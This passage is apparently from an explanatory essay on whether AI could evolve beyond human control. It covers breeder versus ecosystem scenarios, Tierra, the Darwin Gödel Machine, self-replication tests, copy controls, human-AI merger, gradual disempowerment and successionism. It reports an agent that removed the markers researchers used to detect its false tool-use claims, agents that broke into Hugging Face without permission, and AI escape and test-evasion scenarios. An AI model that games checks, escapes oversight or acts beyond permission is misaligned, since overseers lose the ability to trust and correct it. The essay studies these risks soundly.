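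If machines directed their own evolution, there would be less reason to expect blind selection to make them selfish. But humans would still have lost control, because the machines would be choosing which traits to pass on.

### Can a market breed safe AI?

Competition might force a company to breed dangerous AI. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has sometimes made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to expensive legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, although its critics expected competition to produce cheap, unsafe reactors.

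Passengers have a reason to avoid an unsafe airline because they would be on board, but the customer of a dishonest AI agent may profit while someone else is harmed. In such cases the market selects for safety only if courts or regulators make the customer or the developer pay for the harm.

Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI could cause harm in too many ways to list. AI developers also understand their systems less well than engineers understand reactors. Boudry and Friederich still see no reason why either problem would favour selfish AI in particular, because people would go on choosing which systems to keep.

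### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry responded to the comparison with dogs in an April 2026 *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) paper on evolvable AI. They agree that catastrophe is less likely in the breeder scenario than in the ecosystem scenario, but they think AI developers select for a trait that could end the breeder's control.

Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, and neither trait helps the organism escape. AI developers, by contrast, select for cognitive ability. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises the paper's warning that selecting for this ability will make AI systems better at deceiving people and more likely to escape.

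Shepherds bred sheepdogs partly for cleverness, but even the cleverest sheepdog doesn't know that somebody is choosing its mate, or why. A language model, however, can read about how developers choose between models.

Boudry replies that programmers have made chess computers more capable for decades, and that the machines are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

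Chess programs are a poor test, because chess ability includes no knowledge of people or of the computer the program runs on. The biologists argue that a more intelligent system would be better at escaping if it tried, whereas Boudry argues that it wouldn't try. According to the instrumental convergence argument, a system with a long-term goal might try to escape without having evolved any desire to dominate. If so, selecting for intelligence could weaken human control even without making the system selfish.

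Escaping human control may not take much intelligence. *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if many of them cooperated as ants and wasps do.

### Parasites in Tierra

In ecosystem scenarios, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, "even in very simple systems", according to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*. The best-known example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built around 1990.

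Ray put a single program into Tierra, a simulated computer with limited memory. The program was 80 instructions long and did nothing except copy itself. Random errors changed some of the copies, and Tierra deleted old programs when the memory filled up. Ray set no goal for the programs, but those that made more copies before they were deleted became more common.

Parasites soon appeared. One, only 45 instructions long, had lost the instructions for copying and used those of a neighbouring program. In the time needed to copy 80 instructions, it could copy itself about 1.8 times (80 / 45), but only if there were enough hosts nearby.

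The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs began to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs appeared later, followed by cheats that exploited them.

Ray had supplied the first program, but in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), self-replication arose among random short programs. The researchers also ran a version with replication built in. Programs that had to evolve replication reached the same skills as those that started with it, but from a wider range of ancestors.

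Tierra is strong evidence that selfish tactics can evolve without intelligence or intent. It is weaker evidence about losing control, because Ray's programs could run only on his simulated computer, and he could turn it off.

### Who sets the test for the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The April paper argues that modern AI research is moving closer to the ecosystem scenario. One of its main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one and has a language model rewrite that agent's code, then tests the new version on programming problems. Working versions go into the archive and can become parents of later versions.

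After 80 rounds, the share of problems the best agent solved rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents were also editing the code they used to make these changes, so they were partly improving their ability to improve themselves.

Boudry objects that people chose both sets of problems. An agent leaves descendants largely because it does well on a test set by people, and it can't reproduce anywhere else. He quotes a comparison by Anthropic's Claude, in which the machine is like a corn breeder and Tierra is like a dish of bacteria exposed to antibiotics.

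He is right about who set the test, but the experiment also shows how a breeder can get something unwanted. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run software tools. One agent scored well by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect such claims.

Humans may not always write the tests, either. 凤凰网科技's *英伟达年度“最危险”论文！AI自繁衍代码，无限刷级进化* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report, describes a successor called the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the AI also evolves the evaluators that judge its code. That would put it between the two scenarios, since people would still control the closed environment but not every test.

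### Judging AI by its behaviour

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS titled "Domesticated, not feral". In a reply published on 2 July 2026, Müller and colleagues quote him as agreeing that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but as calling their assessment of how close it is "overstated".

They reply that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour. They call this "phenotypic" testing, after the biological term for an organism's observable traits. Such testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks and its developer tests it on 10,000. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, or about 10 percent. If customers then gave the system a billion tasks, it would fail about 10,000 times.

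Boudry answers that breeders always worked this way. Belyaev didn't need to know which genes made a fox tame. But breeders also made mistakes. In the 1960s, American breeders produced the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but contained dangerously high levels of a natural poison and had to come off the market.

AI systems increasingly recognise tests and, unlike potatoes, can behave differently because of them, so a test may be a worse guide to how an AI system will behave elsewhere than to how a fox will.

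Boudry and Friederich anticipate a version of this objection, in which a selfish AI works out which traits its developers want and pretends to have them. They reply that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when selfishness is what the evolutionary argument has to explain. For the explanation to be Darwinian, AI systems would have to become gradually more selfish over many generations without developers noticing and correcting it.

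That is a fair reply to Hendrycks, but it addresses only one route to deception. Ordinary training could also produce a system with unwanted goals. Boudry points out that developers retrain models caught deceiving people, but they can't correct deception that their tests miss.

### How much precaution?

In their reply, the biologists also cite the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think evolvable AI could lead to the collapse of human society, the biologists want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

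Boudry thinks people who apply this principle count the dangers of a technology and ignore the harm of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power left countries burning more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed tens of thousands of people. In 2021 several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of rare blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did. He still accepts that a narrower principle could apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks.

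The biologists' appeal to expert opinion is weak, because the experts they name are Hendrycks and members of their own team. But the two sides disagree less in practice than the argument suggests, since Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Such a ban would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. A hospital, for example, can use AI to read scans without letting it copy itself.

Boudry and the biologists disagree more about how urgent the danger is. In their April paper, the biologists asked whether we are approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for millions of years, while AI has no such history. The biologists replied that they meant that people knew before 2020 how new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated the routes more strictly. That comparison supports acting early,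 but it gives no estimate of how close the danger is.

### One breeder or thousands?

Boudry and Friederich write as if developers control which AI systems get copied. The April paper objects that anyone can copy and change an open-weight model. Even if the company that made the model selects for docility, a website's owner may favour versions that keep users hooked, and criminals may favour versions that get past filters.

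Boudry replies that dogs also had thousands of breeders, with no central authority planning the breeds. Different owners wanted different things, so dogs evolved in many directions. He thinks a variety of AI breeders would similarly reduce the chance that all AI becomes selfish. He adds that criminals who select harmful AI are still breeders, and that the harm comes from their intentions, as it does when a tobacco company makes cigarettes more addictive.

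Variety among AIs may well keep them from all becoming selfish, but a single selfish lineage could be enough to cause widespread harm. Suppose 10,000 groups adapt open models, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing an agent that can copy itself. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A careless dog owner, by contrast, could usually do only local damage.

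### Antibiotics and computer viruses

Controls on copying could also make feral AI harder to remove. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria first, so the survivors tend to be resistant. The biologists think that any imperfect control on evolving AI would similarly select for systems that can evade it, and Boudry agrees.

Suppose there are a million feral agents, and 1 in 1,000 of them is good at hiding. Each clean-up removes half of the agents that are good at hiding and 99 percent of the rest. No agents reproduce between clean-ups.

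| | Ordinary agents | Evasive agents | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| After one clean-up | 9,990 | 500 | 4.8% |
| After two | 100 | 250 | 71% |
| After three | 1 | 125 | 99% |

The clean-ups remove all but 126 of the agents, and they succeed if defenders can find those too. If the defenders stop there and the survivors multiply, the next million agents will be much harder to remove.

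This depends on the agents differing in how well they hide and passing those differences on. If all of them were exact copies, a tool that found one would find the rest. Even living things don't always escape. Vaccination eradicated smallpox although the virus mutated.

Boudry prefers to compare feral AI systems to computer viruses. Some viruses change their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have kept up with them for decades without a true catastrophe. He expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt feral ones in the same way. The Conficker worm is consistent with his view. It infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards and was still on hundreds of thousands a decade later, but it didn't bring down the internet.

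Most computer viruses have no source of mutation, so people write their improvements, whereas a feral AI might write its own. But its size would be a disadvantage. A virus can fit in a file smaller than a photograph, while a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The largest models need expensive computers, whose owners are likely to notice if somebody else is using them.

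Using AI as a guard also assumes that the guards stay loyal and are at least as capable as the systems they hunt. These assumptions are plausible if the escaped system is a copy of an old model, but less so if it is a copy of the most capable system in the world.

### Do parasites spare their hosts?

Boudry also doubts that feral AI would wipe us out, because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and viruses often become less deadly. For example, the myxoma virus that Australia's government released in 1950 at first killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become the most common, because rabbits infected with them lived longer, which gave mosquitoes more time to carry the virus to other rabbits.

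But even these milder strains typically killed 70 to 95 percent of infected rabbits that had no inherited resistance, so a parasite can kill most members of a species without driving it extinct.

Some parasites can also wipe out an entire host species. In 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues linked a skin fungus to the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species. The fungus can infect many species, so it can survive the loss of one host.

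A feral AI would need humans only until machines could keep its computers running. After that it would be more like a competitor than a parasite, and competitors often eliminate each other. Boudry recognises that humans drove many large animals to extinction, but replies that those animals had no protectors as intelligent as humans, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI.

### Can AI systems copy themselves?

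Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems could reproduce without help. The UK AI Security Institute divides the problem into skills, including obtaining money and computing power and keeping a copy running. Its December 2025 Frontier AI Trends Report put the success rate of leading models on such tasks at under 5 percent in 2023 and over 60 percent in 2025.

These scores do not mean that a model would succeed in 60 percent of attempts to escape. If escaping took ten steps and each had an independent 60 percent chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed 0.6 percent of the time (0.6¹⁰). At 95 percent per step, it would succeed 60 percent of the time. The chance of escape can therefore stay low for years and then rise quickly. An agent that could retry failed steps would do better in both cases.

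The institute published an earlier version of the test, RepliBench, in April 2025. The best of the five models tested did well on many of its 20 groups of tasks, but the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Models have since become much better at long tasks, so these results may understate what current models can do.

In 2025 Xudong Pan and colleagues tested the whole copying process in a prepared environment and reported that 11 of 32 AI systems made a separate, working copy of themselves. One of the successful models had only 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Müller and colleagues cite this experiment, among others, in their reply.

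These results are serious, but the researchers provided the computers, the electricity and, in most trials, the instruction to copy. According to The Brighter Side of News's summary of the April paper, known agents cannot fully self-replicate and humans still maintain them. The biologists' July statement that AI systems have "achieved self-replication" must therefore mean only that software can copy itself onto a computer that somebody else keeps running.

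### A population that maintains itself

To replace humans by evolving, machines would have to copy themselves, pass on useful changes and obtain what they need without people being able to stop them. Each system so far has done only part of this.

| System | Makes copies | Passes on useful changes | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Yes | Yes | In a simulated computer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Researchers' software does it | Yes | In a closed environment, with human tests |
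| Self-copying tests | Yes | Not tested over many generations | On computers that researchers provide |
| Computer viruses | Yes | Rarely, without a programmer | On other people's computers |

No test has yet shown a population of AI systems that sustains itself and adapts outside human control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without permission, and another commenter on Boudry's work thinks this already blurs the line between domesticated and feral AI. But the agents were working on an evaluation that people had started, and nobody has reported that they left a line of descendants.

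*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that computers cannot replace humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human help, and get better at it as they do so. If "completely" includes making chips and generating electricity, they are a long way from this. But software could become a serious nuisance much sooner by running on computers that people maintain, as computer viruses do.

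### Controls on copying

The April paper recommends that a human approve any step by which an AI system deploys or hosts itself. It also proposes treating parts of models as genetic material. Developers often change a model with an adapter, a small file of adjustments, or merge the parameters of two models. Reviewers would track the origins of these adapters and parameters and check them before use. Other proposals include licences, regular tests for deception, and ways for humans to override a system.

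On 10 July, Rana and Singh (2026) added in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need a way to tell when such controls should apply. They suggested asking whether a system can become a lineage. An assessor would check whether the system can start new copies of itself, whether those copies keep changes to its instructions, memory or tools, and how such changes arise. The assessor would also check whether anything makes some versions spread more than others, and what the system can reach, such as a browser, a cloud account or a robot.

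Rana and Singh propose that developers record the ancestry of powerful agents and obey fixed limits before releasing them. An agent could not rent computers or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and would have to pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions. These rules are useful, but most are prohibitions. Rana and Singh do not say how much inherited change or selection would be too much, so their thresholds are less measurable than the name suggests.

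The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete", because anything less selects for escape. A simple model suggests that imperfect control could still help a great deal. Let R be the average number of new copies that each escaped copy makes before somebody shuts it down. If R is below 1, a single escape leads on average to a total of

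1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

copies, including the first, and then dies out. With R at 0.8, the total is 5. With R at 0.98, it is 50.

Each copy could also evolve a way around the controls. Suppose one copy in 1,000 acquires a change that raises R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, above 1. The chance that this happens before the lineage dies out is about 0.5 percent when R is 0.8 and about 5 percent when R is 0.98. Imperfect control can therefore stop most escapes, but holding R at 0.98 leaves ten times as many chances for such a change as holding it at 0.8.

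### Models that anyone can download

Most of these proposals rely on the developer keeping the model on its own computers. The developer can then refuse to run a version that lacks a signature, stop an agent that rents a server, and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The developer of an open-weight model loses these powers on the day of release. Anyone who has downloaded the model can remove its safety training, merge it with another model and run it without keeping records. Revoking the signature has no effect if the user's software never checks it. Even a law against releasing self-replicating agents would mostly deter people who obey the law or fear getting caught.

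Developers can test whether an open model can copy itself before they release it, including with its safeguards removed, but they can't test it with every adapter and tool that other people may add later. A model that can't copy itself today might be able to next year with better software around it, and by then nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Companies that rent out computers could provide a second check by verifying who their customers are, refusing to let unsupervised agents open accounts, and shutting down programs that spread without permission. These measures would work best against large models, which need a lot of hardware. They would do little to stop a small model on a personal computer, such as the one that copied itself in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

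## Merger, loss of influence and chosen succession

Controls on copying could stop AI systems from forming a population that competes with people, but AI could still displace people without such competition. People and AI might come to depend on each other so closely that they reproduce as one unit. Companies and governments might stop needing people and so stop looking after them. Some writers also think people should willingly let machines replace them.

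### How two organisms became one

Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside an archaeon, another single-celled organism. The bacterium kept dividing there, and its descendants are the mitochondria that release energy in our cells. Human mitochondria can't live outside a cell and have 37 genes, whereas most free-living bacteria have thousands.

Biologists call this a major evolutionary transition in individuality. Organisms that used to reproduce separately become parts of something larger, which then reproduces as a whole. Animals evolved from single cells in this way, and some insect colonies evolved from solitary insects. Szathmáry, who set out the theory with John Maynard Smith in 1995, warns that evolvable AI could cause another transition.

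Natural selection can act on pairs of organisms only if the pairs themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. Inheritance is often the hardest condition to meet. If a host does very well with a particular bacterium, but their offspring separate and pair with new partners, the successful combination disappears.

Outside conditions can sometimes hold a combination together. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023) describes an experiment with 60 small wells, each containing a community of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded 30 communities and used each of the other 30 to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the most evenly mixed communities, both colours persisted.

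Rainey calls an outside arrangement like this a scaffold. In theoretical models, the partners eventually evolve ways to keep the mixture stable, so it lasts even after the scaffold is gone.

### What a child would have to inherit

Rainey argues that a law or custom could act as a scaffold, causing selection to act on people and AI together. For example, if every child had to receive an AI device with the contents of a parent's device copied onto it, the child would inherit the parents' genes and also whatever the parents' AI had learned from living with them. If some combinations of family and AI led to more surviving children, those combinations would spread.

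A merger of this kind doesn't require brain implants or changes to human DNA. Parents already do something similar when they give a child an old phone with their apps and accounts on it. People also hand down hammers, but Rainey thinks an AI and its owner can become dependent on each other much faster because the AI can learn from its owner and respond.

He considers such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law within a year, but selection would take centuries because human generations are long, while developers replace their models every few months. Selection would also require the families' AIs to stay different from one another. If a company sends every child's assistant the same update, a girl may inherit her mother's photos and settings but little that affects how many children she will have.

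*Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, the introduction to the journal issue that contains Rainey's paper, calls this line of enquiry more speculative than the others in the issue.

Rainey developed the idea with the biologist Michael Hochberg in a 2025 PNAS article, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they point out that AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. They imagine a future in which humans might provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

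In most of the transitions in individuality that biologists study, the partners began as separate lineages. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether a lineage could instead make something itself and then absorb it, which he calls an autogenic transition. Something a lineage makes can also escape from it. For example, a cancer that arose in one dog thousands of years ago now spreads from dog to dog as its own lineage.

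The paper distinguishes three ways AI might become involved in human evolution. A central AI system that never reproduced could change which people had children, but this alone would not create a new unit that reproduces. AI systems that copied themselves could form lasting partnerships with human lineages, as the bacterium did with the archaeon. Parents could also pass AI on to their children as part of raising them, which Rainey considers the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

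He also gives an example that could happen much faster. Companies compete but do not normally reproduce. Suppose a restaurant chain's AI stores its recipes, training methods and decision rules. Somebody could copy the AI to another city, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the first. Chains that did this most reliably would spread, and would tend to keep workers who followed the AI's instructions.

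This seems more plausible than selection among families, because a company can open a branch in months. But the workers would be in a weaker position than mitochondria, because a cell has to pass on its own mitochondria to its offspring, while the company could hire different people for each new branch.

### Would humans keep their interests?

Rainey writes that in every known evolutionary transition, the parts gradually lose autonomy. When an archaeon and a bacterium merged, the archaeon's side gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, a subordinate supplier of energy. The lineage that starts a transition does not necessarily end up in charge. Control could go to whichever partner is better placed to coordinate reproduction and the flow of information, so humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made the AI.

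Hochberg says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is true of the larger organisms, but a person, presumably unlike a mitochondrion, would have feelings about being part of one.

If selection acted on humans and AIs as a merged whole, it would protect people only where their welfare helped that whole to spread. An AI partner might keep its human healthy, because a sick human has fewer children. It might also steer her away from a career or a marriage that made her happy but left her childless. Similarly, a human body feeds its cells but destroys billions every day that it no longer needs.

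People in such a partnership might still have minds of their own. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replies to Rainey and Hochberg that a single unit of evolution need not be a single mind. To share a mind in Shi's sense, a person and an AI would have to maintain a common record of events over time, which both could use and correct and which fitted the person's own goals. A driver who gets lost without satellite navigation depends on it but does not share a mind with it. Shi says nobody has established this closest kind of integration in any current system. So a person could become part of a larger unit and still know what she wanted, but have less and less power to get it.

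### Loss of influence without hostility

People could also lose influence without merging with machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. If machines fill these roles better, that reason to serve people disappears.

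*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper, describes how competition would drive the change. Managers and officials at every level would face pressure to rely less on people, and those who refused would eventually lose their positions to others who complied.

Suppose a government collects 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages. A general strike would soon leave it short of money, so it has to listen to workers. If AI companies later pay 95 percent of its revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 5 percent. The government could ignore the strikers even if no official disliked them.

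*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with countries that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. It names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most people in such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent a lot of oil money on public services and jobs. Their citizens still have little say in how they are governed, so these two countries are better evidence that people can lose influence than that they will become poor. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, but it was already one when it found the oil.

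Culture could change for similar reasons. Beliefs that stop people from having children or working have usually died out with the groups that held them. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have almost none today. If machines did all the work, a society could adopt such beliefs and stay rich and powerful while its human population shrank.

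Changes in one area would make changes in the others harder to resist. For example, voters might support laws to protect their jobs, but AI companies could use their profits to lobby against those laws, and AI systems might write much of the news that voters read.

### Why helpful machines would not prevent it

Suppose everyone has an AI that honestly does what its user asks. A factory owner asks how to survive a price war, and her AI correctly tells her to replace her staff with machines. A finance minister asks where to save money, and his AI suggests closing training colleges, because their graduates will no longer earn enough to pay much tax. Ana, who has lost her job at the factory, asks how to get it back. Her AI kindly explains that nobody will pay her enough to live on.

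Ana is worse off, even though each machine has helped its user and none sought power or deceived anyone. The harm comes from how the users' decisions combine, so making every AI helpful to its user does not remove the danger.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably compete against human-AI teams before they compete against AI alone. A lawyer who signs whatever her AI drafts may finish more cases than a colleague who thinks each one through. If clients prefer the faster lawyer, more legal work will reflect the AI's judgement, even though lawyers still sign it.

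Dependence does not always lead to a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people routinely delegate decisions and keep the ability to change the rules. A patient who lets her doctor choose a drug can still find another doctor. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

### Would people really lose control?

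The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that some people would remain powerful. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies, land and shares, and AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people. People would also be the main customers for culture, so they could reject books and films that made them miserable.

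These protections depend on courts and tax offices continuing to act for people. Unlike a worker, someone who lives entirely on dividends has no wages to fall back on if the state stops enforcing her property rights. People's tastes may not protect them either, because tastes come partly from the surrounding culture. Someone who grew up with stories in which machines make all the important decisions might see nothing wrong with that.

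The same post argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would be unlikely to lose power as long as their AI systems told them the truth, because they would learn what was happening and could agree to stop it. It concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on AI with bad goals or leave a few people in control of everyone else. It estimates that all humans losing control while AI does what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

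Leaders can lose real power while keeping their titles. British laws still need the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. This example also counts against the idea that the loss of power would be gentle, because earlier kings fought to keep theirs. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688.

Whether a company under human control can compete with one run entirely by AI depends on how much that control slows it down. If managers have to approve every decision, their company may lose. But they could let AI make the business decisions and keep only the right to decide what happens to the profits, which would hardly slow the company. This works if they can trust the AI. If they have to check its work, a rival that doesn't will again have an advantage.

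Ordinary people may also resist the change. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like Kulveit's include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People act on what they expect. Customers who believe their bank will fail withdraw their money, which can make a sound bank fail. People who expect to lose power to machines might likewise organise against them long before it happens. Jedlička does not promise that this would end well, and thinks the conflict itself could be among the most serious disruptions.

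*How to Count AIs* (2026) also expects people to keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Votes matter only while officials obey the results, and officials have more reason to obey them while the state still needs its citizens. This is a reason to act early, and *Token Taxes* proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their incentive to look after people.

The objections make it doubtful that every human would lose power to machines that do what people ask. They give less reason to think that most people would keep it. If a few hundred owners and officials kept control, humanity as a whole would not have been disempowered, but Ana would have no more influence than if machines had taken over.

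### Machines as heirs

People who profit from handing work to machines may come to believe that machines deserve to inherit the Earth. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* describes how this view, sometimes called successionism, could spread partly because it excuses what its believers already want to do. That is a reason to distrust the view's popularity, but not an argument against the view itself.

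Long before there was much money in AI, Moravec held that humans should willingly give way to machines. He called future robots our "mind children", and in *Robot* (1999) he wrote that people should give them every advantage and bow out once they can no longer contribute. This view is separate from his forecast that robots would outcompete humans, since he could have made the same forecast and been horrified by it.

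The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, defended a similar view in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think succession inevitable:

1. Humanity has no single authority that could decide its future.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
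4. The most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Sutton accepted that the successors might be enhanced humans instead of machines. He also said we could choose to see AIs as our offspring and be proud of them.

His four reasons support only an uncertain forecast. Countries without a common government have sometimes restrained a technology, as when they agreed to phase out chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The last step also assumes that people could not keep control of more intelligent machines, which Drexler, for one, disputes.

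### "Evolution will do it"

Even if machines were certain to replace biological life, that would not show that the succession is good. The Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for life, but that doesn't make the heat good. The products of evolution aren't necessarily good either, since natural selection produced parental love but also wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. The biologist Thomas Huxley, one of Darwin's main defenders, argued in 1893 that moral progress depends on fighting the process by which the fittest survive, not on imitating it.

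The belief that machines will inevitably replace us is also a poor reason to help them do it. If it is true, our help is unnecessary, and if our actions can change the outcome, we need some other reason to choose succession. A person who thought succession inevitable could still reasonably try to delay it or to make the successors kinder.

Moravec's comparison of machines to children appeals to the relationship between parents and children as well as to evolution. Many parents are glad when a daughter surpasses them, and AI systems do learn from human writing as children learn from their parents. But children usually inherit after their parents have died, and a daughter has no right to evict her living father just because she would make better use of his house.

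The economist Robin Hanson points out that our biological descendants will also change and may end up with values we would find strange. If we accept them as heirs, we need a reason to reject machines that differ from us no more than our descendants do. This is a good challenge to anyone who cares only about human DNA. People who care about what the heirs' lives would be like can accept machines if those lives would be good.

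### Might the successors' lives be worth more?

The best argument for succession rests on how good the lives of artificial beings could be, not on evolution. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if the sacrifice to us is comparatively small. We may one day be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose. They could live without disease or depression and enjoy their lives far more than we do. Shiller concludes that we should then arrange for our own extinction, so that the planet's resources can go to them.

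Machines might also need less power. A human body uses about 100 watts. Suppose that an artificial mind needed 10 watts and that its life went twice as well. The power that supports one person would then support ten such minds, with 20 times as much well-being in total. Nobody would have to die early for machines to replace people, because people could stop having children.

This argument has force. If a machine could suffer as Ana does, its pain would matter as much as hers, whatever the machine was made of. Someone who rejects succession only because the successors would not be human has to explain why species matters so much.

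But nobody knows whether such machines would be conscious. A language model can write movingly about joy whether or not it feels anything, because it learned from what people have written. If the successors felt nothing, they could build cities across the galaxy with no one there to enjoy them.

Uncertainty about whether humanity's successors would be conscious does not by itself defeat Shiller's argument for replacing humanity. Suppose humanity's well-being counts as 8 and its successors' as 160 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. With a 10 percent chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 16, twice that of keeping it. But if people could wait to find out, and replace themselves only if the machines were conscious, the expected value would be 0.1 × 160 + 0.9 × 8 = 23.2. Someone who accepts Shiller's reasoning therefore still has reason to wait,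 unless waiting would waste a great deal or there is no way to find out.

Living people also have claims that such sums leave out. A hospital must not let a patient die to spend the money on creating ten happier people. The patient would lose her life, while people who are never created don't exist to lose anything. Philosophers who care only about total well-being reject this distinction, but most people's morality depends on it.

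Even if humanity died out gradually and nobody was killed, the last generations would lose something. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we do has value for us partly because we expect people to live after us. A researcher may spend her life on a cancer treatment she will never see in use. Machines could finish her research, but there would be no patients left to treat.

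Adults may choose not to have children, but Shiller's proposal requires nearly everyone to make that choice. If some refused, the others could complete the plan only by force. Sutton's first premise, that humanity has no single authority, makes this problem harder for successionists because it means nobody has the right to accept succession on everyone's behalf.

Creating happy machines also would not require humans to disappear. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom compare giving all resources to artificial minds that benefit from them enormously with giving those minds 99.99 percent and humans the rest. The second arrangement is 99.99 percent as good when judged by total well-being. For humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as keeping everything, since even a ten-thousandth of the resources within reach in space would make them extremely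 rich. A strict maximiser of total well-being would still want humans' 0.01 percent, and humans could keep it only if the machines respected the arrangement or somebody could enforce it.
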